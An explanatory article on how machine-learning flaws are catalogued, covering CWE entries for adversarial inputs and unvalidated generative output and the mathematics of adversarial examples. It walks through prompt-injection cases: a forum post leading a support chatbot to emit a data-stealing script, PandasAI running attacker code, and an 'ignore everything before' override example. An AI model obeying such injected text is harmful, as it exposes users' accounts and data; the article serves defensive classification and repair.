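# Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning: How Adversarial Inputs and Unvalidated AI Output Are Classified and Reported

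## What separates a weakness from a vulnerability?

Security specialists catalogue flaws in computer systems as weaknesses or vulnerabilities. A *weakness* is a general kind of mistake that can occur in many products, such as failing to check the length of an input. A *vulnerability* is a particular flaw, usually in a named product, that an attacker can use. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from example data rather than rules a programmer wrote, produces flaws that are hard to classify as either.

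The statement "small changes to a picture can fool image classifiers" is true of many systems from many makers. It doesn't belong on any vendor's bug list because it names no product or version, and no single company could repair the problem and close the entry. A tester might instead report that version 2.1 of a particular face-login product unlocks an account when shown a certain doctored photograph. The technical cause may well be the same, but this vendor can repeat the test, find out which versions behave this way, and warn its customers. Even if it can't correct the classifier, it can add a second check before the account opens, which practitioners would call a mitigation, or withdraw the feature, which they would count as a fix.

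### The catalogues and their keepers

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a list of these conditions called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each numbered entry describes one kind of mistake. Developers can use the list to learn what to avoid, and analysts use it to name the cause of a flaw in terms others will recognise.

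The usual definition of a vulnerability comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that helps vendors work with the people who find flaws. Its online documentation page *Vulnerability* defines the term as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Because the policy can be implicit, a face-login product that opens an account when shown a photograph can have a vulnerability even if its maker never wrote a rule against it. According to CERT/CC, vulnerabilities can arise from software defects, design and configuration decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment.

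A CVE ID, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program, identifies one vulnerability so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same one, according to the program's *Terminology*. The program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign IDs within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that assign IDs to flaws in their own products; others are research groups, national response teams or coordinators such as CERT/CC. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the record for each ID to identify at least one affected product and state the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a CWE entry.

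Practitioners call that labelling *mapping*, and it is the main link between the two catalogues. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025), quick and effective mapping would build consumers' trust in the records and improve trend analysis. To find out whether a kind of mistake is becoming rarer, an analyst has to count the records that carry its label.

CERT/CC publishes its own advisories, called vulnerability notes, under numbers that begin with VU#. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* holds more than 3,500 notes on vulnerabilities affecting more than 2,300 vendors. CERT/CC prioritizes flaws that affect several vendors or that bear on safety, critical infrastructure or national security, as well as sectors new to vulnerability disclosure. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that some notes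 describe several CVE IDs and others describe vulnerabilities outside the CVE Program's scope.

### One weakness, many vulnerabilities

Buffer overflow is a common example. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data. If the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully may crash the program or make it run commands. CWE lists this type of mistake as CWE-120.

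The buffer overflow weakness results in many vulnerabilities, each in a particular product. CERT/CC published VU#117394 in 2003 on a buffer overflow in a core Microsoft Windows library, VU#513062 in 2004 on several in the e-mail program metamail, and VU#440219 in 2011 on one in the client of ScriptFTP 3.3, a file-transfer product. Fixing metamail did not protect Windows users. Spring and colleagues make the same point with web browsers, noting that two browsers that each contain a buffer overflow get separate CVE IDs, although the kind of flaw is identical.

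A weakness can also be present without a vulnerability. Suppose the faulty copying code is in a part of the program that can never run. Spring and colleagues find the CWE specification ambiguous on whether such code counts as an example of the weakness, and note that it would go against secure coding guidance anyway, because a later change could expose it. The CVE Program is clearer that conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities.

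The distinction matters in practice because much routine work depends on CVE IDs. The US National Vulnerability Database requires one for every entry. Spring and colleagues report that when federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners also use CVE IDs. A scanner that recognises version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up that version, find CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an upgrade. A CWE entry prompts none of these steps, because a weakness has no installed version to look for. Spring and colleagues make an exception for the security of individual websites, where owners label configuration flaws with CWE or with the categories of OWASP, a project on web application security.

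Official usage of the two words is less tidy than this account suggests. CERT/CC reproduces definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which a vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. Spring and colleagues call MITRE's use of "weakness" a bit inconsistent and treat it as roughly equivalent to CERT/CC's "vulnerability". More important for machine learning, CERT/CC's definition does not mention a product, whereas the CVE Program's begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". A flaw in a method that nobody owns can therefore easily meet CERT/CC's definition, but meeting the opening words of the CVE Program's requires some argument about what a product is.

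### Two axes for placing a flaw

Much confusion about where a flaw belongs comes from asking two questions at once. Spring and colleagues separate them into two axes.

One way to classify security flaws is by how broadly they are identified. The narrowest level is a deployed instance, which is a single machine or service running a vulnerable product. Organisations find these by scanning their own computers. The next level is the vulnerability in the product itself, which is what CVE IDs and most vulnerability notes identify. The broadest level is the category the vulnerability belongs to, which is what CWE identifies.

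The other axis is the abstraction of the affected thing, and it has four levels:

- A *configuration* is the way in which someone has set up a particular system. The software may be sound and the settings unsafe.
- An *implementation* is the source code or executable program that a vendor distributes. Most of the vulnerabilities that people discuss are at this level.
- A *protocol* is an agreed way for devices to exchange information, such as Bluetooth. If the protocol has a flaw, every implementation of it has the flaw too, though workarounds may reduce the exposure.
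- An *algorithm* is a mathematical procedure that protocols and programs build on. Before machine learning, the term "algorithm vulnerability" usually referred to cryptography.

The table below gives an example of each combination. TensorFlow is a widely used software library for machine learning. MD5 condenses a file into a short fingerprint. Researchers learned to construct different files with the same fingerprint, so a fingerprint no longer proves which file it came from.

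| Affected thing | Deployed instance | Vulnerability in a product | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One Linux machine whose administrator let every user write to its system programs | A product that ships with equally loose permissions by default | Insecure permissions (CWE-732) |
| Implementation | One computer running an affected version of TensorFlow | CVE-2018-10055, in TensorFlow | Buffer overflow (CWE-120) |
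| Protocol | One headset that uses Bluetooth | CVE-2019-9506, in Bluetooth | Plain-text transmission (CWE-319) |
| Algorithm | One server that still relies on MD5 fingerprints | CVE-2004-2761, in MD5 | Weak hash functions (CWE-328) |

Three of the rows each cover one kind of flaw from left to right. The protocol row covers two, because its category is for protocols that send data unencrypted and the Bluetooth flaw is a different problem.

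A flaw's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. The MD5 row is the clearest example. A flaw in an algorithm seems general, but this one has its own CVE ID, is an example of a broader category, and an administrator can find it on a particular server. The column for vulnerabilities in products contains a default setting, a library, a protocol and an algorithm. An abstract flaw is therefore not necessarily a weakness, and classifying a flaw in a learning algorithm as one requires more than showing that it is abstract.

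*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the slides of a later talk by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), lists configuration errors among the things that do not receive CVE IDs, along with single deployed instances and whole categories. This is correct for the administrator's mistake in the left-hand cell of the configuration row, but too broad for insecure defaults, which the CVE Program now tells CNAs to treat as vulnerabilities, since the supplier chose them and every customer receives them.

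Few vulnerabilities fall in the lower two rows of the table. Protocol vulnerabilities are infrequent, and Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the last algorithm vulnerability the existing system had needed to handle was probably the one in MD5, after practical attacks in 2008. People who manage vulnerabilities are much more used to dealing with them in implementations than in algorithms.

### "Instance" and "class"

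The word *instance* has two meanings in this field, which can cause confusion. Spring and colleagues use it to mean a host, such as the office computer that runs the flawed program. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an "instance" of a weakness, meaning a case of it. A product with one flaw and ten thousand customers has ten thousand instances in the first sense and one in the second. Below, "deployed instance" means the machine or service, and "reportable case" means a specific, demonstrable flaw in a named product or service that someone could be asked to fix.

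The word *class* is easy to misread because it has two meanings, and both suggest generality. In ordinary speech, a class of systems is a family, such as all the classifiers trained by one method, and a *class-level flaw* is one that the whole family shares. In CWE, Class is a level in the hierarchy of entries. The top level consists of Pillars, such as "Incorrect Calculation". A Class entry, such as "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption", is more specific but still usually independent of any language or technology. A Base entry has enough detail to suggest methods of detection and prevention. A Variant is tied to a certain type of product, often through a language or technology, such as the misuse of one operator on pointers. An entry's level reflects how abstractly MITRE has described a mistake. It doesn't show how many systems contain that mistake, or whether every system built by some method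 must contain it.

### Where machine learning enters

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input one of several labels, such as "stop sign" for a picture or "malicious" for a file. Its makers train it on examples rather than writing out the rules. The examples usually come with the right labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers fit the examples well. The result is a trained model, or *model object*. A *generative model* is also trained, but it produces new material, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a request.

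Spring and colleagues distinguish the algorithm and the model object from the machine-learning *system*, which also includes the sensors that collect the data, the code that processes it, the monitoring tools and any other software that uses the model's answers. A flaw can enter at any of these points. Some flaws are easy to catalogue. A buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, is an implementation vulnerability like any other. The cases that are hard to catalogue involve what a model has learned to do.

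An *adversarial input* is one that someone has altered or built so that a model mistakes it for something else. Examples include a photograph with slightly changed pixels and a stop sign with a sticker on it. The model can make this mistake even when its code is correct and it applies its weights as its designers intended. CWE-1039 covers the general problem, and a CERT/CC note, VU#425163, covers classifiers trained by one widely used method.

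Whether such an error is a vulnerability depends on the context in which the model is used. Spring and colleagues borrow an argument from their co-author Householder that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a security problem for machine learning once self-driving cars had to read the signs. A misread photograph in a private album violates no security policy that anyone would recognise, but the same mistake in a face-login product lets a stranger into an account.

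Problems with generative models often arise from how a product handles the model's output. A product *passes model output on unchecked* when its code displays, stores or executes that output without first testing whether it is safe to do so. CWE covers this mistake in CWE-1426. PandasAI, a product that lets people question tables of data in everyday language, is a reportable case. According to CERT/CC, an attacker could use its interactive prompt function to run arbitrary Python code through *prompt injection*, an attack in which a language model treats text it reads as an instruction. The attacker types a request, the model responds with code that serves the attacker, and the product runs that code. Language models in general can be manipulated into writing harmful code, but PandasAI ran the code without adequate checks, and its developers could change that.

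## What do the weakness entries for adversarial inputs and generative AI output cover?

CWE has four entries for weaknesses that MITRE treats as unique to artificial intelligence and machine learning. MITRE groups them in category 1446, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which was added in version 4.20 of the list in April 2026.

| Entry | Added | Level | The mistake in plain words |
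|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, adversarial input | March 2018 (version 3.1) | Class | The product recognises an altered or purpose-built input as something it is not, and fails to detect or handle such inputs |
| CWE-1426, generative AI output | July 2024 (version 4.15) | Base | The product uses what a generative model produces without checking it properly |
| CWE-1427, input used for prompting | November 2024 (version 4.16) | Base | The product builds its prompts so that the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions |
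| CWE-1434, inference parameters | September 2025 (version 4.18) | Base | The product runs a generative model on settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, along with version 4.21 for tools that still need the old data format. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports major changes to 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries. Many of these changes probably reflect the new format rather than new thinking about the weaknesses, but an analyst who knows an entry from version 4.20 should check the current page before labelling a record with it.

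### CWE-1039: a recogniser that an attacker can fool

The full name of this entry is "Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism". A perturbation is a change to an input, often a small one. According to the description in MITRE's *CWE-1039*, the weakness is present when three things are true:

- The product uses an automated mechanism, such as machine learning, to recognise complex data (an image or a recording, for example) as a particular concept or category.
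- Someone can modify or construct an input that makes the mechanism detect the wrong concept.
- The product does not properly detect or handle such inputs.

The second condition is broader than the entry's name because it also covers patterns an attacker builds from scratch, which are not perturbations. The third condition narrows the entry, since a recognition error alone doesn't satisfy it. For example, a face-login product that accepts a doctored photograph but then asks for a PIN before opening the account has arguably handled the input.

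According to MITRE, the danger arises when products rely on the classification for security-critical decisions. Possible consequences include unwarranted privileges, disruption of the recognition service, and failures in other software that depends on it.

MITRE says the mistake can enter a product during design or implementation. During design, developers may train the algorithm on too little data, or fail to validate and test it well enough. During implementation, they may fail to check inputs before they reach the algorithm. MITRE labels the weakness "primary", meaning it does not depend on any other weakness, and attributes it to choices made during optimisation, the process that adjusts a model's weights. This wording implies that better choices were available, which is disputed for adversarial inputs.

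MITRE explains in its notes on category 1446 that CWE characterises most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. A classifier that learned the wrong thing from its training examples can therefore have a weakness in the same sense as a program with a missing length check.

Some of the suggested mitigations change the model itself, such as adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data, and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Others leave the model unchanged. A developer can compare the answers of several models, clean or transform inputs before they reach the model, hand doubtful cases to a person, or return less detailed answers so that attackers learn less from each attempt. A vendor that bought its model from someone else can still use most of the mitigations in this second group.

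### An entry with no good place in the hierarchy

CWE-1039 sits directly under two Pillars, the most abstract type of entry. The first, Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693), suits the face-login case well because the recogniser is meant to keep strangers out. It suits a car's sign reader less well because reading signs is part of driving rather than a defence against anyone. The second, Incorrect Comparison (CWE-697), fits if we think of recognition as comparing an input with learned patterns, though this only loosely describes how a classifier works.

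MITRE has not settled the matter either. In a note on the entry, it calls for further investigation and suggests that the problem might be better described as recognising input as an incorrect type. That could make the entry a sibling of CWE-704, which covers incorrect type conversion, a programming mistake in which software treats one kind of data as another.

A more practical difficulty is that CWE-1039 is a Class with no Base-level entries beneath it. Analysts normally prefer to map a vulnerability to a Base or Variant entry, because these are more specific and give more detail about the cause. For example, they can file a memory flaw under CWE-121 if the overflow happened in the part of memory called the stack. But a fooled classifier goes under CWE-1039 whether the cause was thin training data, inadequate testing or a missing check on inputs.

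This is the main reason for the entry's mapping status, "allowed with review". MITRE notes that this part of the hierarchy lacks low-level coverage, and suggests that the gap might reflect a lack of classification-oriented weakness research in the software security community. It asks analysts to look carefully for the original mistake first. If CWE-1039 still seems right, it might be the best entry available, and they may use it.

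The review can change the classification. Suppose a face-login product accepts a printed photograph because the vendor shipped it with the depth sensor switched off. An attacker has exploited the recogniser's error, but the original mistake is an insecure default setting. An analyst who chose CWE-1039 would send developers to retrain the model when they need to change the setting.

### From 2018 to version 4.20

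MITRE's content team submitted CWE-1039 on 12 March 2018, and it appeared in version 3.1 later that month. Over the next seven years, the team made modest changes, revising references and relationships, adding to the mapping notes in June 2023, and updating the list of applicable platforms in July 2024.

The rewrite came on 3 April 2025, in version 4.17, and changed the entry's name, description, consequences, mitigations, detection methods and mapping notes. MITRE announced it as a major update in *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available* (2025). The old name was "Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations". The new name uses nearly the same words but puts the mistake before the technology.

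Version 4.20, dated 30 April 2026, revised the entry's relationships and its real-world examples. The change log lists no earlier revision of the examples, and the entry has only one example. It is CVE-2025-26644, which involves biometric login, according to *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* on GCVE, a public vulnerability database that republishes CWE's data.

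### Do jailbreaks belong in a recognition entry?

A *jailbreak* is a request worded to make a chatbot break the rules its makers gave it. MITRE lists chatbots and large language models among the technologies CWE-1039 covers, along with speech recognition, image recognition and automated cyber defence. It gives jailbreaking as an example and adds that such attacks are better known as prompt injection.

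This passage almost certainly dates from the 2025 rewrite. The change log lists only one revision of the description, and the term "prompt injection" came into use in 2022, four years after the entry first appeared.

There is a reasonable case for including jailbreaks. Many chatbots have a filter that separates acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. If an attacker disguises a forbidden request so that the filter lets it through, the filter is a recogniser that has misclassified an input, which fits the description well. The argument could extend to a chatbot without a separate filter, because the chatbot was trained to recognise requests it should refuse.

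The extension is weaker, though, because a language model that obeys a hostile instruction hasn't necessarily misidentified anything. It may represent the request accurately and still comply, because its training to refuse was too weak or because it gave the attacker's text the same authority as the developer's. The description of CWE-1039 requires the mechanism to detect "a different, incorrect concept", and it is hard to say what that concept would be in these cases.

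The rest of the entry doesn't help much. Its five references date from 2014 to 2018 and concern either neural networks' odd responses to altered images or commands hidden in sound, and none deals with chatbots. The list of consequences also includes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker can do that with ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly.

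Other CWE entries also use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. For CWE-1427, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces a mapping note that lists jailbreaking as a concern that may stem from a different weakness. It also defines prompt injection as an attack-oriented term for modifying prompts, regardless of the weakness that allows it. An analyst who reads only CWE-1039 would conclude that jailbreaks and prompt injection are the same thing and that both belong under that entry.

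The passage stretches the entry too far. CWE-1039 is a sensible label when an attacker gets past a component that classifies prompts. But when a chatbot follows instructions from the wrong person, the label obscures what an analyst most needs to find out, which is how the chatbot came to treat that person's text as an instruction.

### CWE-1426: a product that trusts what the model produces

MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", covers products that invoke a generative AI component whose behaviour and outputs nobody can directly control. The weakness is that the product does not check, or does not sufficiently check, that the outputs comply with its security, content or privacy policy.

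Members of the CWE Artificial Intelligence Working Group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it in version 4.15 on 16 July. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, people from the CWE and CVE communities set up the group to find and fill gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI. The project's leaders and many group members thought it more helpful to publish the entry quickly and add to it later, according to a maintenance note.

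The entry has changed little since the copy MITRE published with version 4.17. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a copy of the entry at version 4.20, lists two modifications. Version 4.19 added that the weakness can be either primary or the result of another weakness, and version 4.20 changed the entry's relationships. The description, mapping status and advice to analysts are unchanged.

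CWE-1426 is a Base entry under the Pillar Improper Neutralization (CWE-707). Neutralising data means making it safe for the next component to process, for example by removing or encoding characters that have a special meaning to that component. The same Pillar covers the classic injection flaws, in which a program passes outside text to another program that runs it as instructions.

MITRE says developers may make this mistake because they overestimate how well input filters or *alignment* (training that teaches a model to behave as its makers intend) work. Its first recommended mitigation is therefore to treat all output as untrusted and run the generative component in a space without special privileges. This matters most for *agents*, systems that let a model's output trigger further actions, because the damage depends on what the available tools can do. An agent that can write files or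 create databases needs more protection than one that can only display text.

One mitigation MITRE suggests is using good and bad examples during training to steer the model towards preferred outputs. This doesn't quite fit the entry, because it may well reduce the number of harmful outputs but does not check for them. A developer who relied on it would be making the mistake that the entry describes. MITRE files this advice under "Build and Compilation" because CWE 4.20 had no phase for training a model. CWE 5.0 introduced lifecycle phases specific to AI, which should suit such advice better.

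### Why MITRE discourages its use

CWE-1426 is at the level of abstraction that analysts usually prefer, but its mapping status is "discouraged". CWE-1039 is more abstract, yet its status is more permissive. MITRE discourages mapping to CWE-1426 because the entry may undergo major changes as researchers learn more about the subject, and because people often misinterpret it.

The likely misinterpretation is that CWE-1426 covers anything that goes wrong with a model's output. It covers only failures to *validate* output, and many problems that show up in the output have other causes. MITRE specifically warns about prompt injection, which it describes as an attack that works against many different weaknesses. It asks analysts to make sure that the root cause is not some other, well-known mistake, and offers three alternatives:

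- CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection attacks in which someone adds further prompts to the model's input or output.
- CWE-94 (code injection) when output goes directly into a component that parses and executes code.
- CWE-116 (improper encoding or escaping of output) when the product should have encoded the output before passing it on.

A "Research Gap" note on the entry explains why such advice is necessary. Early research on a new technology tends to focus on attacks, their effects and ways to limit them, and rarely on the underlying mistakes. Terminology changes quickly, and there may not be enough detailed real-world cases to reveal a pattern. MITRE adds that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws, except that the hostile text comes through a model.

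MITRE compares this to second-order SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In the second-order attack, someone stores a fragment of SQL in a harmless place, such as the name field of a user profile. The program saves it safely, but another part of the program later reads it back, treats it as trustworthy because it came from the program's own database, and builds it into a command. Similarly, passing text through a language model does not make it safe.

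The advice against using CWE-1426 is sound. But if analysts follow it, the number of records with that label will be almost useless as a measure of how often products fail to check model output, and MITRE will have fewer examples to help it improve the entry. Some analysts use the label anyway, and GCVE lists three CVE records that carry it.

### Where each entry locates the mistake

CWE-1039 and CWE-1426 differ mainly in which part of the product is at fault. In CWE-1039, the fault is in how the recogniser and the checks around it handle input. In CWE-1426, the model is expected to be unreliable, and the fault is in the surrounding product, which used the model's output without checking it.

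One way to tell the two weaknesses apart is by whether the output itself looks wrong. A face-login classifier has two possible answers, "the owner" and "someone else". When an attacker fools it, it returns "the owner", which is a valid answer but a false one, so inspecting the answer won't reveal the problem. The product needs other evidence, such as a second sensor, a confidence score or a PIN. But when a language model returns a command to delete files, the product can examine the command and refuse to run it, even without knowing the prompt that led to it.

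This also affects who can fix the weakness. A company that builds its product on another company's language model usually can't retrain the model, but it can control what its own code does with a reply. The product's developer can therefore correct the mistake described in CWE-1426, but may share responsibility for the one in CWE-1039 with whoever trained the model.

The distinction is less clear when the policy concerns content. A product can check a reply for executable code fairly mechanically, but deciding whether the reply is abusive or reveals private information takes judgement, and developers often use another trained classifier for this. MITRE recommends such monitors, commonly called guardrails, as a mitigation for CWE-1426. If an attacker can fool the guardrail, a product that added it to address CWE-1426 may now have CWE-1039.

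### Worked example: a chatbot reply that runs a script

The root-cause advice is easier to follow with a concrete case. Suppose a company that hosts websites has a support chatbot, and the chatbot consults posts in the company's user forum when it answers questions. An attack could go like this:

1. An attacker writes a forum post telling the chatbot to end its answers with a certain script, a short program for web browsers.
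2. A customer asks a question, and the company's software copies the post into the prompt as background.
3. The language model takes the post as an instruction and includes the script in its reply.
4. The company's web page inserts the reply as HTML, the language in which web pages are written.
5. The customer's browser finds the script in the page and runs it. The script copies the account details on the screen and sends them to the attacker.

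Most people would call this prompt injection, which correctly describes the attacker's technique but doesn't identify the outcome or the developer's mistake. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that telling a vulnerability from its underlying weakness is one of the biggest challenges for newcomers. Some choose a label that reflects the outcome of the vulnerability instead of the condition that caused it, as "account theft" would here.

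The analyst can find the cause by asking which correction would have stopped the script from running, however it got into the reply. Filtering the forum posts would stop only some wordings of the attack, while encoding the reply at step 4 would stop all of them. Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes for displaying them, so the browser shows the script as text instead of executing it.

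A second test involves no attacker. A customer asks how to add a script to her own website, and the chatbot replies with a working example. If the page inserts the reply as HTML, her browser runs the example. The same flaw appears without an injected prompt or a faulty reply, so it must lie in the page.

This flaw is called *cross-site scripting*, and CWE lists it as CWE-79. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines it as a product's failure to neutralise user-controllable input before placing it in a web page served to other users. The forum post meets that definition because the attacker controls the text and another customer receives the page. CWE-116, from the list of suggestions, is also accurate, but it is a Class that covers every kind of structured message. CWE-79 is the better label because it is a Base entry specifically for web pages. MITRE states that its suggestions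 are not comprehensive, so CWE-79 can be used instead.

Although a browser does parse and execute code, CWE-94 is more useful for products like PandasAI, which run the model's output as code. A support page is only meant to display an answer, and its flaw is that it lets the answer become part of the page's markup.

CWE-1426 also covers part of what went wrong, since the company failed to validate output from a generative model. MITRE describes the entry's only listed real-world case, CVE-2024-3402, as a chain in which CWE-1426 leads to CWE-79. The product, a graphical interface for ChatGPT, checked the model's input but not its output. Both labels are informative in a chain, but if the record has room for only one, CWE-79 is more useful because it points developers to a repair they already know how to make.

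Even specialist guidance can confuse the attack with the cause. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* includes a scenario much like this one, in which a web application displays unsanitised output and a victim's browser runs the script. OWASP attributes the attack to insufficient validation of *prompts*. Its recommendations are better than that explanation. It advises encoding output according to where the product will use it and treating the model like any other user.

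### CWE-1427 and CWE-1434

The chatbot company's software also lets a stranger's forum post influence what the model does, and encoding will not solve this problem. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from external data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from developers' directives. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE (2024) credited the AI Working Group with helping to prepare the release that included it.

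An example in GCVE's copy of the entry shows that the mistakes are separate. A small program asks the user for two CWE numbers, puts them in a prompt and has a chatbot explain the difference. It encodes the reply correctly, so no script can run. An attacker types a number, then tells the chatbot to ignore everything before it and write a pirate poem about parrots. The chatbot explains the two entries and then writes the poem. The fix is to reject any input that isn't a CWE number, which works because the program expects nothing else. A support chatbot can't use such a simple test because it has to accept ordinary sentences.

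Not every injection through the chatbot would belong under CWE-1427. MITRE asks analysts to confirm that the mistake was improper neutralisation while building the prompt. If the product drew on a third-party source that it should never have trusted, perhaps an open forum, the root cause may be a different weakness.

CWE-1427 has also made part of the advice on CWE-1426 out of date. That advice is to map most prompt injection cases to CWE-77, the entry for command injection. It dates from July 2024, four months before CWE-1427 was added as a more specific child of CWE-77, and MITRE had not revised it by version 4.20. CWE-1427 is a Base entry whose mapping status is simply "allowed", so an analyst who has confirmed that the prompt's construction was at fault should generally choose it over CWE-77.

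CWE-1434 is the newest of the four, and MITRE (2025) announced it with version 4.18. It concerns *inference parameters*, the settings that govern how a trained model produces its output. A common one is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A high temperature may suit a program that suggests names for a pet but be wrong for one that writes database commands. Both programs use the same weights, so changing the setting may be enough to fix the problem.

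### What belongs only to AI?

Category 1446 is for weaknesses unique to AI, and category 1447 is for general software weaknesses in products that use or support AI. MITRE places CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both, and only CWE-1039 in category 1446 alone. The double listing probably means that these three are familiar mistakes in neutralising data or choosing settings, here involving a generative model, because a weakness can't literally be both unique to AI and common in other software.

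The remaining 13 weaknesses in category 1447 are not specific to machine learning. They include cross-site scripting, missing authorisation checks and unsafe handling of file paths. MITRE observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses like these.

CWE does not allow analysts to map a vulnerability to either category, because a category is a group of weaknesses rather than a weakness. Analysts have confused categories with Class entries often enough that CWE 5.0 renamed categories "groupings". MITRE suggests that a high-level Pillar or Class might still apply to a flaw that is specific to AI. For a fooled classifier, that entry is currently CWE-1039, whose status requires review.

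## Is being fooled by adversarial input inherent in the learning algorithm?

In its entry on adversarial input, MITRE attributes the mistake to choices that developers could have made better. CERT/CC instead called it "a vulnerability in the algorithm" in VU#425163, a note dated 19 March 2020. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence what a model classifies can force it to make errors of the attacker's choosing if its developers trained it by gradient descent. If CERT/CC is right, a more careful developer who uses the same method will have the same problem.

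*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times. In *stochastic* gradient descent, the version CERT/CC specifies, each adjustment uses only a small random sample of the examples.

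CERT/CC says that an adversary who can interact with such a system can "always" fool it, given enough effort and some information about the data or the model. In the cases it knew of, this took anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. CERT/CC limits the note to this algorithm and acknowledges that other machine-learning systems fail in other ways.

### The formal statement

The note also gives the claim in mathematical form, using these symbols:

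| Symbol | Meaning | In a face-login product |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The input, as a list of numbers | The colour values in a photograph |
| *y* | The label | "Stranger" |
| *θ* | The weights | The numbers that training adjusts |
| *f*(*θ*, *x*) | The network's answer to *x* when its weights are *θ* | The login decision |
| *L* | The loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse | High if the product labels a stranger "owner" |
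| E | The average over inputs and their labels | The average over photographs |
| *θ*⋆ | The weights with the lowest possible average loss | The ideal recogniser, by this measure |
| *θ̂* | The "good enough" weights that training finds | The recogniser that the vendor ships |
| *x*′ | The altered input | The doctored photograph |
| *ε* | A limit on the difference between *x* and *x*′ | How much doctoring the attacker may do |
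| *y*′ | The label that the altered input receives | "Owner" |

The aim of training is to find

*θ*⋆ = min over *θ* of E[ *L*( *f*(*θ*, *x*), *y* ) ]

or, in words, the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. (Strictly, this should be "arg min", because *θ*⋆ stands for the weights that produce the minimum and not for the minimum itself.) Computing *θ*⋆ is often impractical, so developers use stochastic gradient descent to find *θ̂* instead. CERT/CC claims that anyone can then take the trained network and find an *x*′ that differs from *x* by less than "some arbitrary" *ε*, although the network gives *x* the label *y* and gives *x*′ an arbitrarily different label *y*′.

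CERT/CC doesn't specify how to measure the difference between two inputs, or require *y*′ to be wrong. It is also unclear whether "arbitrary" means the attack works however small *ε* is. A simple classifier shows why these gaps matter.

### A classifier with 1,000 features

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a face-login product uses one with 1,000 features, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A score above zero means "stranger" and a score below zero means "owner". A stranger's photograph scores 0.5.

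The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, all by the same amount *d*. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × *d*, so together they lower it by 10 × *d*. The score reaches zero when *d* is 0.05, and any larger *d* changes the output from "stranger" to "owner".

If the attacker can't change any feature by as much as 0.05, no attack will work on this photograph, because moving every feature against its weight lowers the score as much as possible. This threshold is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.5 divided by 10. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula that moves the input twice that far, which here would change each feature by 0.1 and lower the score to −0.5.

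Random changes affect the score much less because most of their effects cancel out. If each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.016. A vendor could therefore test the product on thousands of grainy photographs and never see this failure.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same arithmetic to explain why inputs with many features are easy to attack. As the number of features grows, the largest change to any one feature stays the same, but the combined effect on the score grows. With 100,000 features, each with the same weight as before, and the same score of 0.5, a change of just over 0.0005 per feature would be enough.

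The example also shows what is wrong with an "arbitrary" *ε*. If *ε* limits the attacker to 0.01 per feature, the score can't fall below 0.4 and the label can't change. An attacker who can choose the starting photograph can look for one that scores almost zero and flip its label with a tiny change. CERT/CC's statement is therefore false if it applies to every input. If it applies only to some, it is trivial, because such inputs exist for any classifier that has a boundary between two answers, including one that is always right.

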